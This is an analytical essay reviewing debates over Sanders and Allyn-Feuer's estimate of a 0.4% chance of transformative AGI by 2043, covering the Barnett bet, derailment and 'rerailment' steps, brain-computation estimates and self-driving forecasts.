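Sanders had a similar argument with Matthew Barnett, a researcher who had published a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Barnett counted AI as transformative if it caused world output or energy use to exceed its previous yearly peak by 30%, or left fewer than a billion people alive. His model estimated when there would be enough computation to train an AGI. Sanders commented that this left "a giant missing link", the chance that training an AGI would cause any of those things. He thought the first AGI would probably be very expensive and uneven, and might need years or decades of improvement before output or energy use jumped by 30% in a year.

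Barnett conceded that his post had neglected this, but said he had deliberately given his final forecast a long tail to allow for high costs, regulation and other delays. He also doubted that running costs would be prohibitive, partly because he accepted a much lower estimate of how much computation the brain performs.

The two then made a bet, and the economist Bryan Caplan set out its terms in *Explosive Growth Bet* (2023). Barnett wins if, in any year before 1 January 2043, either real gross world product or world primary energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. Sanders then pays him whatever $4,000 of VOO, a fund that tracks large US companies, bought at the closing price on 1 July 2023 is worth by then. Otherwise Barnett pays Sanders the value of $1,000 of the fund bought at the same price. Caplan made his own bet against Barnett at the same odds, $2,000 to $500,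 on gross world product alone. He expected political obstacles such as building permits to hold growth back, however good the technology became.

With $4,000 against $1,000, the break-even probability is 20%, since 0.2 × $4,000 = 0.8 × $1,000, with the stakes measured in shares of the fund. The shares would probably be worth more in a world of explosive growth, which would lower the break-even probability in dollars. If they were worth three times as much there, for example, it would be about 8%.

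The bet cannot test an estimate under 1%, because someone who put the chance of explosive growth at 5% would also gladly take Sanders's side and expect to win. The bet also does not measure the paper's test, which is whether AI can do nearly all valuable work as cheaply as people can. Output could grow by 30% in a year while many jobs still needed people, or AI could pass the paper's test shortly before the deadline, too late to produce such a jump.

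## Where Sanders gave ground on derailments, brain computation and self-driving

The five derailment steps cut the paper's estimate from about 1.06% to 0.4%. Sanders conceded more about these steps than about self-improvement, mostly to one critic. That critic called the paper "a central example of the multiple stage fallacy" but also pointed out inconsistencies in its estimates. Sanders thanked the critic for identifying actual stages instead of just invoking the fallacy.

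### Taiwan, regulation and the order of the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, mostly because of Taiwan, which had 92% of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing in 2019. They gave such a war a 75% chance of pushing transformative AGI past the deadline. That makes a 30% risk of delay, so they put the war step at 70%. But the war step comes after the chip step, so its estimate should be conditional on companies having already expanded production massively. The critic thought Taiwan would matter far less by then.

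Sanders called this "a great criticism" and said the Taiwan odds might be too high because he and his coauthor were "too anchored to today's distribution of production". He gave no new figure. The concession can't change the result much, since removing the risk of war altogether raises the final estimate only to 0.57%. Sanders could have partly defended the original odds, because about three-fifths of the 46% for chips and power comes from cases in which AGI needs no more AI chips than companies were already making. Production in those cases could still be concentrated in Taiwan.

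Another commenter doubted that losing TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made the leading AI chips, would matter so much, because Samsung and Intel were only a generation or two behind. Sanders expected a delay of "a handful of years" while engineers adapted their designs and Samsung found or built the capacity. If transformative AGI was likely to come in the five or ten years before the deadline, he said, a delay of a few years "might have a 50/50 shot" of pushing it past 2043. The paper put that chance at 75%. Using 50% for every severe war would raise the war step to 80% and the final estimate to 0.46%.

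The critic objected that heavy regulation would slow both algorithms and hardware, so if both advanced fast enough to complete the technical steps, governments probably hadn't regulated much. The paper argues the reverse, that success would alarm people and bring regulation. Both effects are plausible, because regulation could come early and prevent success, or come later in response to it.

The critic also thought the paper ordered its steps sometimes by time and sometimes by logic. The paper gave the five technical steps about a 1% chance of all happening by 2043, so if they do, the last one probably happens just before the deadline. A war or pandemic would then have little time to intervene, and the chance of derailment should be far below the paper's 62%.

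### A chain in two parts

Sanders replied that if the five technical steps have happened, "It's already done." Derailments come earlier and affect whether those steps succeed. The critic pointed out that some derailment estimates nevertheless assumed that AGI already existed, and that the authors couldn't simply multiply estimates that rested on different assumptions. Sanders then restated the chain:

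- the chance of developing transformative AGI, assuming no derailments: about 1.06%
- the chance of avoiding derailment, in a world otherwise on track: about 38%

The product is still 0.4%, but the timing problem disappears, because a pandemic in 2025 can derail a world that would otherwise have succeeded in 2042. The objection about regulation is also much weaker, because the technical steps now describe what would happen without regulation. The critic accepted the clarification and no longer necessarily disagreed with the 70% for regulation, but still disputed the 70% for war.

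The restated chain works only if the technical estimates leave out derailments entirely, but they don't quite do so. When discussing power plants, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say "increasingly stringent AI regulations" could force developers to build in the United States, which would make it harder to get enough power. They then count regulation again in its own step. The overlap is probably small, but it makes the final estimate too low.

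Christiano had asked whether the authors thought a war between China and Taiwan would make AGI impossible. Sanders was annoyed, and asked him to "extend some principle of charity". He repeated the paper's point that the figures covered only delays past 2043, which most wars, pandemics and depressions would not cause. Christiano apologised for the confusion and said he had been trying to show that he didn't understand what the 70% measured. He now took it to be how much thinking about war lowered the forecast, and suggested that the authors also list considerations that would raise it.

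Sanders also said that he and his coauthor expected high odds of delay because they thought transformative AGI was likely to arrive near the deadline, if at all. If it were easier to build, it could arrive earlier, and a war would be less likely to push it past 2043. Readers who raise the technical probabilities should therefore also raise the chance of avoiding derailment. Doubling the product of the technical probabilities to 2.1% gives an overall chance of 0.8% if the chance of avoiding derailment stays at 38%, but 1.3% if the extra time raises it to 60%.

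### Events that speed things up

Christiano's suggestion exposed a gap in the restated chain, which lets a world that is on track fall off but doesn't let one that is off track get back on. Another commenter had noticed the same gap and guessed that an invasion of Taiwan had perhaps a 20% chance of making transformative AGI more likely. The paper has a step for the harm such a war would do, but no separate step for any boost.

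The critic of the derailment steps proposed adding "rerailments", events as extreme as a derailment that put the world on track when it otherwise wasn't. The examples were an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligence that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods AI with investment. If each has a 5% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. The critic then combined the two ways of succeeding:

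0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 ≈ 14%

That is more than 30 times the paper's estimate. With only a 1% chance for each event, the total is still about 3%.

The calculation has a mistake in the critic's favour. By the critic's own definition, a rerailed world is only *on track*, so a war or depression could still derail it. Applying the 38% to both groups gives

(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.14) × 0.38 ≈ 6%

If each event has a 1% chance, the corrected total is about 1.5%. The final estimate exceeds 1% once the combined chance of rerailment reaches about 1.6%.

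The critic anticipated the best reply, which is that worlds on track are probably only just on track, while those off track often miss by decades. In the paper's cost table, for example, an AGI that needs 10^20 FLOPS and runs on chips ten times as cost-effective as those of 2023 costs about $25,000 an hour. An investment boom would be unlikely to cut that cost a thousandfold. A rerailment would also have to fix every missing step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say their chip and power estimates already allow for some chance that AI transforms manufacturing, so adding all three events could count some of the same acceleration twice. These are good reasons to go below 5% for each event, but they don't show that the combined chance is below 1.6%.

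Sanders made none of these objections. He replied that he and his coauthor "didn't explicitly allocate probability to those scenarios", and that doing so was "very reasonable" and gives much higher numbers. This is his most important concession, since the paper's summary had denied neglecting such parallel paths. He didn't adopt the critic's 5% or withdraw the 0.4%. But to defend the headline of less than 1%, he would have needed to argue that such events are very unlikely, and he didn't.

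The critic cared less about whether the probability was 1% or 3% than about whether it was 3%, 30% or 60%, which depended mainly on the technical steps.

### How much computation a brain does

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their 16% for running costs on an estimate that the brain's computation amounts to 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPS. They reached that estimate by adjusting earlier work by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, both of Open Philanthropy. Cotra counted about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, each firing about once a second. Treating each firing as one operation gives 10^15 FLOPS, which she raised to 10^16 in several calculations to be safe. Carlsmith's methods gave estimates from about 10^15 to 10^21 FLOPS.

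Allyn-Feuer and Sanders added five orders of magnitude to Cotra's figures. Three were for the complexity of real neurons, because other researchers had needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the behaviour of one neuron. The other two were for how often neurons compute. They argued that a neuron, which can fire about 100 times a second, is also computing when it "decides" not to fire.

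Christiano didn't think a computer had to simulate neurons so closely to do the same useful work. He also pointed out that AI already matched people on a range of visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computation that the estimate implied. Sanders denied assuming that precise simulation was necessary, but said he could be "pretty easily persuaded to go a bit lower". He gave three possible reasons:

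- A neuron's maximum firing rate overstates how much information it carries, perhaps by a factor of ten.
- A smaller artificial network might reproduce a neuron, even though researchers hadn't found one.
- Imitating one artificial unit might also take many synapses, so the comparison could run the other way.

Sanders said that lowering the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. The paper's cost table gives the same result. With the other steps fixed, raising the 16% to 26% would increase the final probability from 0.4% to about 0.65%, and raising it to 36% would increase it to about 0.9%. This concession alone keeps the final probability under 1%, but leaves very little room for any other correction.

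A commenter who tried the online calculator objected that labeling computing needs relative to "a human brain" hid how unusual the brain estimate was. The commenter guessed that including the authors' own uncertainty about the brain would double or triple the probability. Christiano also objected that one range had to cover both uncertainty about the brain and progress in algorithms.

The $25-an-hour cutoff makes the step even more sensitive. Several combinations in the table cost almost exactly $25 an hour, including an AGI that needs 10^17 FLOPS on chips ten times as cost-effective as those of 2023. The paper counts these as failures. Counting them as successes would add nearly 10 percentage points to the 16%, as much as lowering the brain estimate tenfold.

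### Cars that drive on 10^14 FLOPS

Christiano used self-driving to test the paper's estimate of brain computation. He read the paper as giving less than a 15% chance that AI using 10^17 FLOPS could match a human brain by 2043. If driving uses a tenth of the brain, the equivalent figure for a car is 10^16 FLOPS, and he thought self-driving cars used closer to 10^14. He argued that Sanders and his co-author should therefore have been shocked if such cars worked at all. They could learn little from the cars' slow progress, because their view of computation already predicted it.

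He also complained that Sanders was counting the same evidence several times. Weak algorithms or weak computers would each explain why self-driving cars were struggling, yet Sanders also used those struggles to argue that learning from the real world would be slow.

"Excellent argument," Sanders replied. "Maybe we should update on that, though I find myself resistant." He listed things self-driving cars still did much worse than people, such as learning quickly, handling heavy snow and understanding a firefighter who waves them around a burning car. He said these abilities might need orders of magnitude more computation, but admitted he didn't know.

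Sanders later tried applying the paper's method to driving. If driving takes 1% of the brain's computation, it needs 10^18 to 10^19 FLOPS. Adding four orders of magnitude of uncertainty on each side gives a range from 10^14 to 10^23. He argued that a forecaster using this range in 2010 would have been "surprised but not stunned" to learn that 10^14 was enough, especially after hearing that the work would take 13 years and the result would still fall short of human driving. He acknowledged that his reasoning was motivated.

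This defence shows that driving doesn't refute the method, but an outcome at the very bottom of a range is still evidence that the range is too high. Sanders's range gave the lowest level about a 10% chance. Success at 10^14 FLOPS would be five times as likely under a view that gave that level 50%, so it should shift opinion toward that view. The size of the shift depends on whether the cars can really drive. Sanders thought that learning one mapped city was a much narrower achievement than driving anywhere, and guessed that brittle driving might take 0.1% of a brain while robust driving took 10%.

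The exercise led him to admit that, in hindsight, "we should have spent some pages modeling rates of AGI progress" in the paper. He had been thinking of early AGIs, which he expected to be "horribly inefficient by later standards". If the first AGI arrives in 2035 and needs 10^19 FLOPS, and the requirement falls tenfold every three years, AGI would need only 10^17 by 2041. On chips 100 times as cost-effective as those of 2023, that would cost about $2.50 an hour. Without a model of this kind, it's hard to tell whether the range describes the first AGI or the best one available by 2043.

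Sanders was also "pretty open to updating higher" on the 40% for fast learning, but said his coauthor was somewhat more pessimistic. He still thought real-world feedback would be a bottleneck. Companies can simulate millions of games of Go overnight, but they have to send cars onto real roads to find out where their simulations are wrong.

### What self-driving should show by 2030

Christiano asked for a forecast that would let people test the argument. He proposed comparing a self-driving car with a tourist driving in a random US city, and gave about an 80% chance that the car would match the tourist within ten years. He disclosed that he had already lost a bet by being too optimistic about robotaxis. Sanders gave a 75% chance that the tourist would still have the edge in 2030. He thought it fairly probable, however, that robotaxis would be widely deployed across the United States by then.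 He also said which outcomes would change his AGI forecast:

| Outcome | Effect on Sanders's AGI forecast |
|---|---|
| By 2030, robotaxis still struggle with crowded parking lots and rare situations | Lower |
| By 2030, robotaxis are widespread in the US but rare elsewhere, as are personal self-driving cars | Unchanged |
| By 2030, self-driving is superhuman on many measures, not just crash rates | Higher |
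| By 2030, self-driving cars quickly learn new areas, signs and rules, and spread rapidly across all countries | Much higher |
| By 2043, most cars and trucks still don't drive themselves | Much lower |

Sanders was regularly riding in Cruise's driverless taxis in San Francisco when he wrote this. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding, and by the end of 2025 was carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This fits the slow, city-by-city rollout Sanders had predicted, and would give him no reason to raise his forecast if it continued at that pace.

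The outcomes are specific enough to be useful, but they can overlap. Robotaxis could be widespread in the United States and still struggle in parking lots, and Sanders didn't say which outcome would count in that case. Driving is also an indirect test of AGI, because AI could transform research and office work while self-driving cars still had trouble in snow.

### After the contest

In one reply, Sanders apologised for "seeming disingenuous" and added, "I think I will stop posting here for a while." He returned to comment on the contest results, and his exchange about derailments and rerailments seems to have come after that.

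Sanders congratulated the winners but was surprised that five of the six winning essays were about the risks of AI rather than its arrival by 2043. He had expected three winners for each question, then reread the rules and found no such promise in them. He called the outcome "a bit disappointing for everyone who wrote on the second topic" and would have liked to know in advance if the judges were more interested in safety.

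He also criticised a winning essay on "dissolving" AI risk, which estimated the risk in stages. At first he thought it used a kind of average that made probabilities look smaller without adding information. After rereading the essay, he withdrew part of this criticism and agreed with another commenter that the greater error was "assuming independence of each stage", much the same error that critics had accused his own paper of making.

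In a separate comment, Sanders defended the argument that financial markets didn't expect transformative AGI soon. He calculated that a company with a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the gains from doubling the world economy for ten years should be worth about $10 trillion. AI companies' spending, hiring and valuations were far below that scale. He admitted the evidence wasn't conclusive, given how badly investors had recently mispriced Nvidia. The argument is weaker now that the industry's capital spending has reached roughly $600 billion a year, according to Wiblin's figure for 2026.

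A brief web search found no newer forecast from Sanders.
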